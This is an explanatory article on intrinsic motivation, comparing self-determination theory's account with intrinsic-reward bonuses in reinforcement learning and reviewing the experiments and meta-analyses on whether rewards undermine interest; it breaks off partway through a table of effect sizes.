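# Intrinsic motivation in self-determination theory and intrinsic reward in reinforcement learning

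## How did intrinsic motivation get from animal psychology into reinforcement learning?

Intrinsic motivation is a concept from psychology, and since about 1990 computer scientists have built versions of it into learning programs. The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, who founded self-determination theory, use the term to mean doing an activity for its inherent satisfaction rather than for a separable outcome such as money or praise. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers in that field call a reward intrinsic when the program earns it for novelty, surprise, learning or control rather than for success at a set task.

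The psychological and computational uses of "intrinsic" both go back to a mid-twentieth-century dispute among psychologists about why well-fed animals explore. In psychology, a typical case is a child absorbed in a wooden puzzle who carries on after the adults have stopped watching. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is a program in a simulated maze that receives a small bonus whenever it reaches a part it has rarely visited. Both keep going without the prospect of a prize. But on Ryan and Deci's account the child finds the puzzle satisfying, while the program is adjusting its behaviour to raise a number, so it isn't obvious that "intrinsic" describes the same property in both.

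### Hull's drives and the animals that did not fit them

The disputed theory was Clark Hull's. According to *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019), Hull traced all drives to four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. Lack of food produces a hunger drive, which makes the animal active, and any behaviour that reduces the drive becomes more likely next time. For Hull, reward is drive reduction. His account is based on homeostasis, the body's way of holding variables such as temperature near a fixed level. Read strictly, the theory implies that an animal whose needs are all met has no reason to do anything.

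Animals and people work for things other than food and water, which Hull explained with the idea of secondary reward. A neutral stimulus that repeatedly accompanies a primary reward becomes rewarding itself because it predicts the primary one. Money is the usual human example. Secondary rewards lose their power unless the primary reward still sometimes accompanies them. Psychologists call this loss extinction.

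Exploration fitted this scheme badly, but Berlyne (1966), in *Curiosity and Exploration*, recalled that psychologists had ignored it until about fifteen years earlier, apart from a few isolated studies. One of these early studies was Henry Nissen's 1930 experiment, reprinted in Warden's *Animal Motivation* (1931). Nissen put twenty male rats, one at a time, in a compartment next to an electrified grid. Beyond the grid lay a large box of alleyways with wood shavings, corks, wooden blocks and a rubber mat. The rats came straight from cages with plenty of food and water. After each crossing, Nissen usually gave the rat eight to ten seconds in the box, then returned it to the start. The rats crossed six times each on average in twenty minutes. Rats in three comparison groups, for which the far side held food they weren't hungry for, water they weren't thirsty for, or nothing, averaged between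 2.7 and 3.7 crossings.

Nissen was more cautious than later accounts, which tend to report as plain fact that rats will endure shocks to explore. His animals varied so much that he called the result "not entirely reliable statistically", and the comparison rats took several shocks for almost nothing in return. He also left open the possibility that the taste for novelty was learned. Perhaps a hungry young animal moves around, finds food, and comes to be attracted to new places by association. An experiment on adult rats could not exclude this secondary-reward explanation.

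In 1950 Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a complicated mechanical puzzle. The monkeys got no food or water for solving it, but over many hours of handling it they learned to unlatch it without error. One of Harlow's reports from that year has "intrinsically motivated" in its title, which Ryan and colleagues consider the first use of the term. Other laboratories soon reported similar results. Butler found that monkeys would learn to tell stimuli apart when the only reward was a chance to look around. Montgomery let rats whose needs he had satisfied choose between their nest and a maze, and they preferred the maze.

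Hull's followers kept defending his theory. In 1961 Brown, in *The Motivation of Behavior*, still rated it as probably the most useful one available, while allowing that it might be inadequate in places. Brown explained exploration by arguing that novelty makes animals anxious and that investigating the novel thing relieves the anxiety. But an anxious animal could relieve its anxiety more easily by staying away, and Montgomery found that frightened animals explore less.

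The secondary-reward explanation was the more serious attempt because it needed no new drive, but two observations count against it. Animals and children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. Exploring also keeps its appeal without further pairing with food or water, whereas the appeal of a secondary reward should extinguish. The second observation seems to be stronger evidence because it also applies to adult animals like Nissen's, whose early history nobody can reconstruct.

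*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter by the computer scientist Andrew Barto (2012), is the fullest account of how the idea moved from psychology to machines. According to Barto, the dispute was over why animals find exploring rewarding, since nobody denied that it helps them find food and escape routes. Either an animal learns during its life that exploring is useful, or evolution built the reward in. The evidence favoured the evolutionary explanation.

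### White's competence and Berlyne's novelty

If exploring is a primary reward, the simplest fix is to add it to Hull's list. Psychologists proposed an exploratory drive, a manipulation drive, an activity drive and a drive to avoid boredom. The Harvard psychologist Robert White objected to calling these drives. As Barto summarises the argument in White's *Motivation reconsidered* (1959), no bodily deficit causes them and no final act like eating ends them. The reward also often seems to come when the supposed drive increases, as when an exploring rat seeks out novelty. If the reward came from reducing curiosity, rats would explore in order to become bored, which is absurd.

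White instead treated exploring, handling things and playing as expressions of one motive. He called the goal competence, meaning effective interaction with the environment, and the motive effectance motivation. Effectance is the satisfaction of having an effect on the world, whether or not the person intended that effect. Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) quote White's later explanation that someone who is exploring can't anticipate the results, so the feeling can't depend on achieving a particular one. In White's account, a baby who swats a hanging bell and hears it ring feels effectance even if the swat was an accident. White also thought that the interest lasts only while the situation still offers something new. He didn't try to replace Hull's explanation of hunger and thirst, and wrote that effectance fills "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis".

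Daniel Berlyne asked which features of a situation arouse curiosity, a question White had mostly left alone. He proposed novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity. He also argued that a little novelty is pleasant, but that as novelty increases, an aversive effect grows and overtakes the pleasure, so animals and people should like intermediate levels best.

In one such experiment, from 1957, Dember, Earl and Paradise let rats run in a figure-eight track with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. To a moving rat, horizontal stripes look nearly constant while vertical ones flicker past, so the vertical loop is more complex. Rats that began by preferring the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, and rats that began in the vertical loop rarely switched. To check that the rats didn't simply prefer vertical lines, the experimenters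 ran a second version with horizontal stripes in one loop and plain walls in the other, and the rats moved towards the stripes. Dember and Earl proposed that a stimulus becomes simpler to an animal as the animal gets used to it, so the level of complexity it prefers gradually rises.

Barto also cautions that learning from surprise is different from being motivated by it. Many learning theories, and most machine-learning algorithms, use the difference between what a learner expected and what happened to correct the learner's predictions. A program can learn from surprises in this way without seeking them out. Berlyne made the further claim that surprise motivates animals to seek it out.

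Within psychology, later work built more directly on White's idea. Richard deCharms added that intrinsically motivated people see themselves as the cause of their own actions, and Deci began testing the effect of rewards on human volunteers in the early 1970s. Self-determination theory grew out of that work and includes competence as one of three basic psychological needs.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

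The starting idea of reinforcement learning came from the same animal laboratories. At each time step, the learning program, or agent, observes a *state*, such as its position in a maze, and chooses an *action*, such as a step north. It then enters a new state and receives a *reward signal*, a single number. In the standard set-up, the designer supplies the *reward function*, the rule that produces this number. The agent learns by changing its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions in each state, so that it receives more reward over time.

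"More reward over time" needs a definition, since an agent may have to give up reward now to get more later. The usual one is the discounted return:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here *r* with a subscript is the reward signal at that time step, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose reaching the maze exit gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9. An agent can expect a return of 1 from one step away, 0.9 from two steps away, and 0.81 from three. A *value function* is a table or formula that gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy.

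Many agents learn a value function and use it to evaluate their own actions. A step from a state worth 0.81 to one worth 0.9 counts as good even if the reward signal was 0, because the rise in expected return itself acts as a reward. Barto notes that this mimics secondary reward in animals, while the signal from the reward function corresponds to primary reward. He adds that the agent corresponds only to the part of an animal that learns from reward. The machinery that computes the reward signal is technically part of the agent's environment, but in an animal it would be inside the head.

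So reinforcement learning, like Hull's theory, has primary rewards and secondary rewards learned from them, but it doesn't commit to what the primary rewards are. The old dispute over which kind of reward exploring is then becomes a question about where exploring belongs in the agent. If exploring were a secondary reward, the agent would need nothing extra to reproduce it, because its value function would come to favour exploring wherever exploring had led to reward. If exploring is a primary reward, it has to be part of the reward function.

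There is a practical reason for putting it there as well. In a large maze where only the exit pays, a new agent receives zero after zero. Its value function is flat and gives it no direction, and it may wander for a very long time before it finds the exit by luck. A bonus for unfamiliar places gives it something to learn from straight away. The usual way to include one is to add it to the task reward:

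$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \beta \cdot r_{\text{int}}$$

The extrinsic reward, r_ext, defines the set task, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and the weight β (beta) sets how much r_int counts relative to r_ext. Suppose reaching the exit of a maze gives an extrinsic reward of 1, and each first visit to a square gives an intrinsic reward of 1. With β at 0.01, and ignoring the discount, a hundred new squares are worth as much as the exit, so the bonus mostly guides the agent until it has better information. With β at 1, each new square is worth as much as the exit, so the agent may earn more by exploring the maze before leaving. With β at 0, the bonus disappears. The learning algorithm receives only the total, *r*, and treats it the same way whatever the mixture.

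Choosing β is therefore not a mere technicality. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, warn that an intrinsic reward in effect redefines the problem the agent is solving, so that the agent may pursue the bonus at the task's expense. They suggest making the bonus fade with time, or giving the agent a kind of childhood in which only intrinsic rewards count, followed by a maturity in which only the task does. (They write the weight as τ.)

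### From curious agents to the playroom

Forerunners include Douglas Lenat's AM of 1976, a program that used rules of thumb about what is interesting to direct its search, but the reinforcement-learning version of intrinsic motivation begins with Jürgen Schmidhuber. According to his *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, his 1990 agents contained a model that predicted what they would observe next, and they received intrinsic reward in proportion to the model's errors. In 1991 he changed the reward to the expected improvement in the model's predictions. This removed the incentive to keep observing random noise, which always produces prediction errors but contains nothing the agent can learn.

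Schmidhuber's example is an infant who tires of things it already understands and of things it can't understand at all, and keeps looking for effects it can learn. This is close to Berlyne's preference for intermediate levels, and Barto classes Schmidhuber's later work, which rewards compressing experience into a shorter description, as a modern descendant of such theories. Later research has also relied on the 1991 work's engineering point that curiosity needs no separate learning system. Once improvement produces reward, the system that learns to reach ordinary goals will also learn to seek improvement.

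Barto, Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez made the link to the psychologists explicit in 2004 with *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*. The 2014 overview *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* credits that paper and a 2005 follow-up with first pointing out how the computational work related to the psychological studies. Barto says that White's view of competence greatly influenced the group. They took from it the idea that an animal at play builds up a stock of reusable skills, which it can later combine to solve new problems.

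Their test bed was a simulated playroom, a five-by-five grid containing a light switch, a ball, a bell, two coloured blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is playing and the bell rings. Since the agent can't tell the blocks apart in the dark, it has to switch on the light, find and press the blue block, switch off the light, and kick the ball into the bell. Barto and Şimşek count fourteen actions. An agent that already knows how to work the lights, the music and the bell has a much shorter problem to solve.

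The agent learns those simpler skills through intrinsic reward. The designers mark changes in light and sound as noteworthy. When the agent first happens to cause one, for example by turning on the light, it starts to learn a skill for causing that change and a model that predicts it. The intrinsic reward is proportional to the model's prediction error. At first the agent returns to the switch repeatedly for this reward, but as its predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on to something else. Barto and Şimşek describe this as getting "bored", and the quotation marks are theirs.

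The playroom agent's purpose comes from White, but its reward is closer to Berlyne's ideas. The agent is rewarded only for effects that its model failed to predict, not for having an effect as such, and Barto and Şimşek call this use of surprise "merely a starting point". White also tied effectance to novelty, so the reward is closer to his idea than it first appears. Still, a program can collect rewards for surprise without being good at anything, and it remained an open question whether a different formula would come closer to competence. Some psychologists now hope that such formulas can help their own field. Deterding and colleagues think "competence" covers at least three different things in self-determination theory, and they want its theorists to use these formulas to define the term more precisely.

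## What does self-determination theory mean by intrinsic motivation?

White and Berlyne tried to explain why animals and people explore at all. Self-determination theory starts from the observation that two people can work equally hard at the same thing for different reasons. One student does her homework because the subject interests her, and another does it to please a teacher. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, therefore sort motivation by kind rather than amount, and call it intrinsic when a person does an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence".

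### Inherent satisfactions and separable outcomes

The satisfaction is interest or enjoyment, and it is inherent because the person feels it while doing the activity and couldn't get it without the activity. *Intrinsic Motivation*, an overview on the theory's website, describes the pleasure as "inextricably tied" to doing the activity. For example, a child enjoys a wooden puzzle while working on it, and nobody could give her that enjoyment afterwards.

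A separable outcome is anything the activity leads to that is distinct from doing it. Money, grades, praise and avoiding punishment are obvious examples, but the overview also counts some feelings, such as pride or shame when people look back on finished work, and satisfaction at having reached a goal. So if the child works at the puzzle mainly for the satisfaction of having finished it, her motivation is extrinsic, even though the reward is a feeling. This is stricter than everyday usage, and the line can be hard to draw. Someone absorbed in a crossword enjoys both the solving and the prospect of a full grid, and few solvers could say how much each motivates them. According to the overview, most motivation is a mixture.

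Ryan and Deci's definition concerns the person's own reasons, so play and exploration can be intrinsically motivated even though they bring practical benefits that might look like separable outcomes. Playing helps a child develop, but that isn't why she plays. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* (Di Domenico and Ryan, 2017) quotes a similar evolutionary argument, that people who took no satisfaction in learning, and waited for someone to reward them for it, would be less likely to discover new foods or work out where game animals migrate. On this view, the practical benefits explain why people came to find these activities satisfying, but people do them for the satisfaction.

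Psychologists have also differed over whether to define intrinsic motivation by the task or by the person. Ryan and Deci trace this to the two theories that the concept's inventors opposed. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that separable rewards such as food and money motivate all behaviour. His critics answered that some activities are their own reward, so they studied what makes a task interesting. Hull's critics answered that some activities satisfy innate psychological needs rather than bodily ones, so they studied those needs. Ryan and Deci build their theory on needs. When they call a task intrinsically interesting, they mean only that many people find it interesting.

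### Competence, autonomy and relatedness

In self-determination theory, people have three basic psychological needs. Competence is the need to feel effective, and Di Domenico and Ryan include in it a sense of growing mastery at activities that stretch one's abilities. Autonomy is the need to feel that one acts willingly and that one's actions are one's own, without outside coercion or inner conflict. Relatedness is the need to feel connected to other people and cared for by them.

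Autonomy is the easiest of these to misread, because in ordinary English it suggests independence. In Ryan and Deci's sense, an apprentice who follows instructions closely because she sees the point of them is acting autonomously, while a freelancer who works alone through the night for fear of failing is not.

These needs differ from Hull's drives, in which a lack of something, such as food, makes the animal act. Ryan and Deci assume that healthy people are curious and playful from birth, and they say that good conditions catalyse this tendency rather than cause it. Suppose a girl picks up a guitar because the sound interests her. She notices that she is improving and feels that playing is her own idea. Both experiences satisfy needs, so she keeps playing. If every attempt goes badly, or if a parent starts timing her practice, she loses that satisfaction and her interest is likely to fade.

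Ryan and Deci hold that feeling competent raises intrinsic motivation only when people also feel autonomous, meaning that they see themselves as the origin of what they do, an idea taken from deCharms. A guitarist whose parents force her to practise may know that she plays well and still not choose to play on a free afternoon. This requirement separates the theory from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's work on flow, the state of total absorption in a challenge one can just manage. People in flow also act for the sake of the activity, but Di Domenico and Ryan point out that flow theory doesn't treat autonomy as essential.

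Relatedness affects intrinsic motivation only in some cases, according to the overview.

### Cognitive evaluation theory

Cognitive evaluation theory is the part of self-determination theory that predicts when rewards, feedback and other outside events will raise or lower intrinsic motivation. Deci and Ryan set it out in 1985 to explain the results of experiments on such events.

The prediction depends on how the person experiences the event. If a pupil hears a teacher's comment as information that she is doing well, she feels more competent, and her intrinsic motivation should rise. If she hears it as an attempt to steer her, she begins to see the cause of her behaviour as outside herself, and her intrinsic motivation should fall. Small changes of wording could make the difference. "You've worked out how these fit together" is mostly informative, while "Good, you're doing just as you should"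 adds some pressure.

Ryan and Deci report a good deal of evidence for this. In several early studies, positive feedback raised intrinsic motivation and negative feedback lowered it. Vallerand and Reid found in 1984 that changes in felt competence accounted for these effects. Ryan had found in 1982 that feeling more competent helped only when people also felt autonomous. Threats, deadlines, directives and competitive pressure all lowered intrinsic motivation, while choice tended to raise it. Expecting to be paid for a task also tended to lower it, and this result has caused more argument than all the others.

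Schools show a similar pattern. Pupils whose teachers support their autonomy are more curious and eager for a challenge. Pupils whose teachers are very controlling learn less well, especially when the work is complex or creative. Some of the classroom evidence may instead reflect teachers becoming more controlling when a class is already bored. The laboratory studies don't have this problem, because the experimenter decides who gets which treatment.

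The overview calls the meaning an event has for a person its "functional significance", and says that it varies with temperament and personal history. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If a deadline doesn't reduce someone's interest, a defender can always say that this person didn't experience it as controlling. To prevent this, experimenters have to decide beforehand which treatment is controlling, or measure felt competence and autonomy separately from the result. Vallerand and Reid's finding about felt competence is therefore more useful than another demonstration that praise works.

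Cognitive evaluation theory applies only to activities that a person already finds somewhat interesting, so it does not explain how to get someone to willingly do a dull task such as filling in a tax return.

### Extrinsic motivation that is wholly one's own

After early childhood, most of what people do is extrinsically motivated, like filing a tax return. Ryan and Deci divide extrinsic motivation into four types, according to how far people have made the reason for acting their own, a process they call internalisation. For example, a boy memorising a list of spellings that he finds dull may have internalised the reason for learning them fully, partly or not at all.

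Under *external regulation*, a boy learns his spelling words because his parents will punish him if he doesn't. Under *introjected regulation*, he learns them because he would feel guilty or worthless if he failed. He has taken in the pressure without really accepting the reason for it. Under *identified regulation*, in an example from Ryan and Deci, he accepts the work as important because he hopes to write and sees that writers need to spell. Under *integrated regulation*, he has also thought about how the work fits with the other things he values, and taking care over words has become part of who he is. He learns the list willingly and without inner conflict.

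He is still extrinsically motivated, because he learns the list in order to write well, which is separate from the learning itself. If he woke up able to spell every word in English, he would put the list away without regret, whereas a boy who loved the oddities of English spelling would be sorry to have nothing left to learn.

The theory therefore keeps apart three properties that ordinary speech tends to run together:

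| | Does the pressure or reason come from within? | Does the person experience the action as their own? | Is the activity its own reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External regulation | No | No | No |
| Introjected regulation | Yes | Only slightly | No |
| Identified regulation | Yes | Largely | No |
| Integrated regulation | Yes | Fully | No |
| Intrinsic motivation | Yes | Fully | Yes |

Guilt is internal, but a person acting from guilt may feel as pressured as one acting under threat. In the overview's words, "not all internal motivation is intrinsic motivation". A reward that arises inside a person is therefore not enough to show that the person is intrinsically motivated.

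The main evidence for a continuum in Ryan and Deci's paper comes from a 1989 study of primary-school children by Ryan and Connell. They asked the children why they did things like homework, and sorted the answers into external, introjected, identified and intrinsic reasons. Types that are adjacent in the theory correlated more strongly than types further apart, as one would expect if they lie on a continuum. Children with more external reasons showed less interest and effort, and tended to blame others, such as the teacher, when things went wrong. Children with more introjected reasons made more effort, but were also more anxious and coped less well with failure. Children with more identified reasons enjoyed school more.

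The study supports the idea that extrinsic motives differ in how autonomous they are. However, it didn't include integrated regulation, so it can't show that integrated and intrinsic motivation are different. That distinction is mainly based on how the two are defined.

People do not necessarily move along the continuum in order. A person can start at any point, and someone who values an activity can go back to doing it under pressure if a controlling mentor takes over. A reward may also lead people to try an activity that they then discover they enjoy. Their motivation changes because of that discovery, whereas internalising the original reason more deeply would only have made them more willing to work for the outcome.

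Relatedness matters most here, because people usually take up a dull task when someone they feel close to values it. Competence helps them adopt the goal, and how deeply they adopt it depends on autonomy. In a 1994 experiment, Deci and three colleagues gave people an uninteresting task. A meaningful reason for doing it, together with support for autonomy and relatedness, led people to internalise its value. In controlling conditions they internalised it less, and what they did internalise tended to be only introjected.

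### How psychologists measure it

Experimenters can't directly observe why a person is doing something, so they have most often inferred intrinsic motivation using the *free-choice* measure. A volunteer works on a task, such as a puzzle, with or without a reward. The experimenter then says that this part of the study is over and leaves the volunteer alone with the task and a few distractions. The longer the volunteer spends on the task during this time, the more intrinsically motivated the experimenter takes them to be.

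This measure doesn't depend on what people say about themselves, so a version of it can work with animals. But using it means assuming that no extrinsic reason remains once the experimenter has gone, and introjection is an obvious exception. A volunteer who did badly may return to the puzzle to restore her self-respect, and that time would be counted as interest. The measure can also underestimate interest, because a volunteer who loved the puzzle may have already solved it or may find the distractions even more interesting.

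The other common method is to ask people how interesting and enjoyable they found the activity. Laboratory studies usually ask about the particular task, while field studies more often ask about a whole area of life, such as school. These questions are closer to the definition, but they rely on people understanding their own motives and distinguishing the pleasure of doing a task from the pleasure of having done it well. Researchers also can't use them with babies or monkeys. Questionnaires on the needs have gaps too. Deterding and colleagues found that the most widely used competence scales mainly concern performing well, with items such as "I think I am pretty good at this activity".

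Di Domenico and Ryan mention that researchers have occasionally coded people's facial expressions and handling of objects for signs of interest. This avoids questionnaires, but looking interested in a task doesn't show why someone is doing it. Conclusions about intrinsic motivation are safest when people both return to the task unprompted and say they enjoyed it. If someone persists without enjoyment, the motive may be guilt or wounded pride, according to the theory.

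### Are the needs causes or labels?

The theory holds that needs help cause behaviour. The psychologists Kou Murayama and Hayley Jach challenged this in a 2024 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which Deterding and colleagues call "hotly debated". The theory would explain a child's exploration, for example, by her need for competence. Murayama and Jach agree that assuming such a need is useful, because it lets us predict that the child will also look for feedback and stick at hard problems. But they object that nobody has explained the need itself. In their view, it is a black box that supposedly generates the behaviour, and because it seems to account for so much, researchers stop asking what is inside.

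An unexplained need is also hard to define. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether satisfying the need for competence improves mathematics marks, and must decide whether to adjust for self-esteem. She should if self-esteem is a separate influence on marks, but if it is part of feeling competent, the adjustment removes some of what she is studying. Without an account of what the need consists of, she has no principled way to choose.

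On Murayama and Jach's alternative, lower-level mental processes produce the behaviour, and people then notice a pattern in it and call the pattern a need. Their example is a model of curiosity that Murayama published in 2022, which Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, cite as a good case of using reinforcement learning to build psychological theory. It runs in a loop:

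1. A person notices a gap in her knowledge and estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it.
2. If the estimate is high enough, she goes looking for the information.
3. Finding it feels good, so she values that sort of information more in future.
4. What she has learned shows her new gaps, and the process starts again.

Such a person would look as though she had a need to master her surroundings, although no part of the model represents one.

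The model assumes that information is rewarding without specifying which information or how much. Murayama and Jach admit that something like a motive remains in the model, and say that researchers should try to explain that too. A larger gap for self-determination theory is that the loop doesn't represent whether the person feels free or pressured, so it can't currently reproduce the findings on deadlines and controlling teachers.

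Scarantino (2025) replies in *Motivational constructs* that motives are still real causes after researchers have explained how they work, just as an engine still moves a car after someone has worked out how its parts fit together. Deterding and colleagues describe two other replies from the same year. Sheldon and Ryan objected that Murayama and Jach leave out the "why", the content that energises behaviour, and argued that the explanation should include people's experience of choosing and enjoying things alongside the cognitive and neural processes. Elliot and Sommet discussed motivation as a hierarchy, with broad temperaments above motives and motives above particular goals.

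Deterding and colleagues suspect that the two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "levels". Cognitive scientists usually follow David Marr, who distinguished what a system is for, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry the procedure out. The levels in a hierarchy of temperaments and goals are different, since one can ask about the procedure at each of them. In Marr's terms, they say, self-determination theory explains what the need for competence is for, and its researchers are collecting evidence about the brain, but it has no worked-out account of the procedure. Deci sketched one in 1980, in which a person becomes aware that some goal might satisfy a need, chooses that goal, and then acts and checks the result until she reaches it. Nobody turned the sketch into a formal model, and recent presentations of the theory leave it out. Deterding and colleagues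 think that reward formulas from artificial intelligence could provide a formal account of the procedure, as well as the "why" that Sheldon and Ryan found missing.

Murayama and Jach seem to be right that the mechanism is missing, but that doesn't mean the needs are only labels. The claim that competence helps only when accompanied by autonomy is specific enough to be proved wrong, and if it is right, any mechanism that replaces the needs will have to produce the same result.

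### Intrinsic motivation without needs

Other psychologists define intrinsic motivation without referring to psychological needs. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation* (2018), Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues describe an activity as intrinsically motivated when the person sees it as its own end. Normally, an activity is a means to a separate goal. The more the activity and the goal merge in the person's mind, the more intrinsic the motivation. They call this merging means–ends fusion.

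They list four things that bring it about. For a woman who swims to clear her head, the activity and the goal will fuse more if swimming has regularly cleared her head (repeated pairing) and if nothing else she does has the same effect (uniqueness). It also helps if swimming seems to her the right sort of activity for the purpose (similarity), and if her head clears while she is still in the water rather than the next morning (immediacy). Woolley and Fishbach (2023), in *The Means–Ends Fusion Model of Intrinsic Motivation*, give the same four. Outside this theoretical work, *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* applies the definition to New Year's resolutions and explores whether people abandon them partly because the benefits are too separate from the effort.

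Fishbach and Woolley, in *The structure of intrinsic motivation* (2022), contrast their fusion view with approaches that define intrinsic motivation by its content, meaning what the person gets out of the activity. On the fusion view the content doesn't matter, so a poker player for whom playing poker consists of winning money could be intrinsically motivated. For Ryan and Deci, money is a standard example of a separable outcome. The boy with integrated reasons for learning to spell sees a close fit between the work and the writer he wants to be. On the fusion view that fit should make his motivation more intrinsic, but Ryan and Deci would still call it extrinsic.

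The definitions are closer than these cases suggest. The overview on the theory's website describes pleasure that accompanies an activity and is inextricably tied to it, which is close to the idea of an end that has fused with its means. The accounts differ more in how they explain intrinsic motivation. Repeated pairing of means and end resembles the way Hull thought secondary rewards form, and it can't easily explain why babies explore before they could have learned what exploring brings. A defender of needs can say that some activities are satisfying from the start because of what people are like. Kruglanski and colleagues can answer that pairing is only one of four routes to fusion, and that a baby's pleasure in a new sight is about as immediate as a reward can be. That still doesn't explain why a new sight pleases a baby.

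Experiments on payment are more likely to detect a difference. If immediacy helps fuse an activity with its goal, paying people promptly should make the activity feel more like an end in itself than paying them late. Cognitive evaluation theory predicts that payment will lower intrinsic motivation whenever people experience it as controlling, however quickly the money arrives.

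## Do rewards undermine intrinsic motivation, and would a reward-maximising agent show it?

Paying someone for a puzzle she already enjoys gives her a second reason to do it. Around 1970, most psychologists assumed that the two reasons would add up. According to *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019), behaviourists and theorists of work motivation both expected engagement to rise while the pay lasted and then return to its old level. Edward Deci, then a doctoral student, predicted that it would end up below that level, a drop that psychologists call the undermining effect. This matters for the comparison with machines because reinforcement-learning researchers also usually add intrinsic and extrinsic reward together.

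### Paid puzzles and certificates for drawing

Deci (1971), in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, gave 24 students Soma puzzles, in which oddly shaped blocks fit together to match a drawing. Each student came for a session on three separate days. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext and secretly timed how long the student kept working on the puzzles instead of reading a magazine. In the second session, twelve of the students earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, the experimenter told them the money had run out. The experimenter never mentioned money to the other twelve.

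The paid students spent an average of about 248 seconds on the puzzles in the first break, 314 in the second, when pay was on offer, and 199 in the third, after it had ended. The unpaid students spent 214, 206 and 242 seconds. From the first session to the third, the paid group fell by about 50 seconds and the unpaid group rose by about 28. Lavorata (2013), in *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, gives the net difference as 77.6 seconds. (Ryan and colleagues describe a small decline in the unpaid group, but Deci's figures show a rise.) The result was only marginally significant. The paid group had also started 34 seconds ahead, and a group that starts high by chance tends to fall back even if pay has no effect.

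In Deci's second experiment, two teams of four wrote headlines for a college newspaper. One team got 50 cents a headline for three weeks. Deci timed the writers, assuming that more interested people work faster. The unpaid team kept getting faster over the term, while the paid team hardly improved after the money stopped. Speed is a shaky measure of interest, though, and eight people is a tiny sample. In the third experiment, Deci repeated the puzzle study with praise instead of money. The praised students stayed interested, while the other students' interest declined.

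In 1972 Deci switched to measuring free choice only once, after the task, and most later researchers did the same. With no earlier session to compare with, they used the unrewarded group to estimate how interested the rewarded group would have been without the reward. Deci again found that paying people for solving puzzles lowered their engagement, but paying them just for turning up did not. Praise raised engagement only among men.

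Ryan and colleagues think that the 1971 paper "would very likely not be published" today, but that it is important for its free-choice measure and the question it raised.

The psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett reported a better-designed experiment in 1973. At a nursery school on the Stanford campus, they picked out children aged three to five who already liked drawing, and assigned 69 of them at random to three groups. The final results cover 51. Children in one group agreed to draw in order to win a fancy certificate. Those in another group drew first and then got the same certificate as a surprise. The rest drew without any award. One to two weeks later, the teachers put the drawing materials out during free play while observers watched from behind a one-way mirror. Children who had drawn for the certificate spent 8.6% of their time drawing, against 16.7% for those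 who got nothing and 18.1% for those who got the surprise. (Lavorata reports the first two figures as percentages of children, but Lepper and colleagues measured time.)

The children in the surprise group won the same prize for the same activity, so having a prize can't by itself have put anyone off drawing. Only the first group had drawn in order to get the prize.

Similar results appear in subjects who are unlikely to think much about why anyone is rewarding them. In 2008 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello gave 20-month-old toddlers a desirable toy for helping an adult, and these toddlers later helped less than those who had received praise or no response. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* notes that Harlow's monkeys also handled their puzzles less once rewards were introduced. Both results are hard to explain by sophisticated reasoning about rewards.

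### The dispute over the averages

By the 1990s there were enough experiments for meta-analyses, but these produced conflicting results. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) combined 96 experiments and concluded that rewards don't generally lower intrinsic motivation. They found that praise raised it, and that the only negative effect was a very small one that occurred when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task.

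Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, answered with a meta-analysis of 128 studies, which found that most kinds of tangible reward undermined intrinsic motivation. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) called Cameron and Pierce's 1994 analysis "seriously flawed" because it had left out about a fifth of the effects as outliers and had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones. The second objection seems stronger, since cognitive evaluation theory makes no prediction about dull tasks.

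Meta-analysts usually express such effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. At a *d* of −0.40, the average rewarded person spends less free time on the task than about two thirds of unrewarded people do. An experiment with twelve people per group, like Deci's first, would detect an effect of that size only about one time in seven. In a later direct replication with 24 undergraduates, engagement fell in both groups, but so small a sample provides little evidence for or against the effect.

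The largest recent synthesis is a doctoral thesis by Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, which covers 142 randomised laboratory experiments. Its free-choice results are close to those of 1999:

| What people got the reward for | Free choice, Deci and colleagues (1999) | Free choice, Lehtivuori | Reported interest, Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.16 |
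| Finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 | No clear effect |
| Reaching a standard | −0.28 | −0.24 | +0.11 |
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.26 |
| All rewards together | −0.24 | −0.28 | No clear effect |

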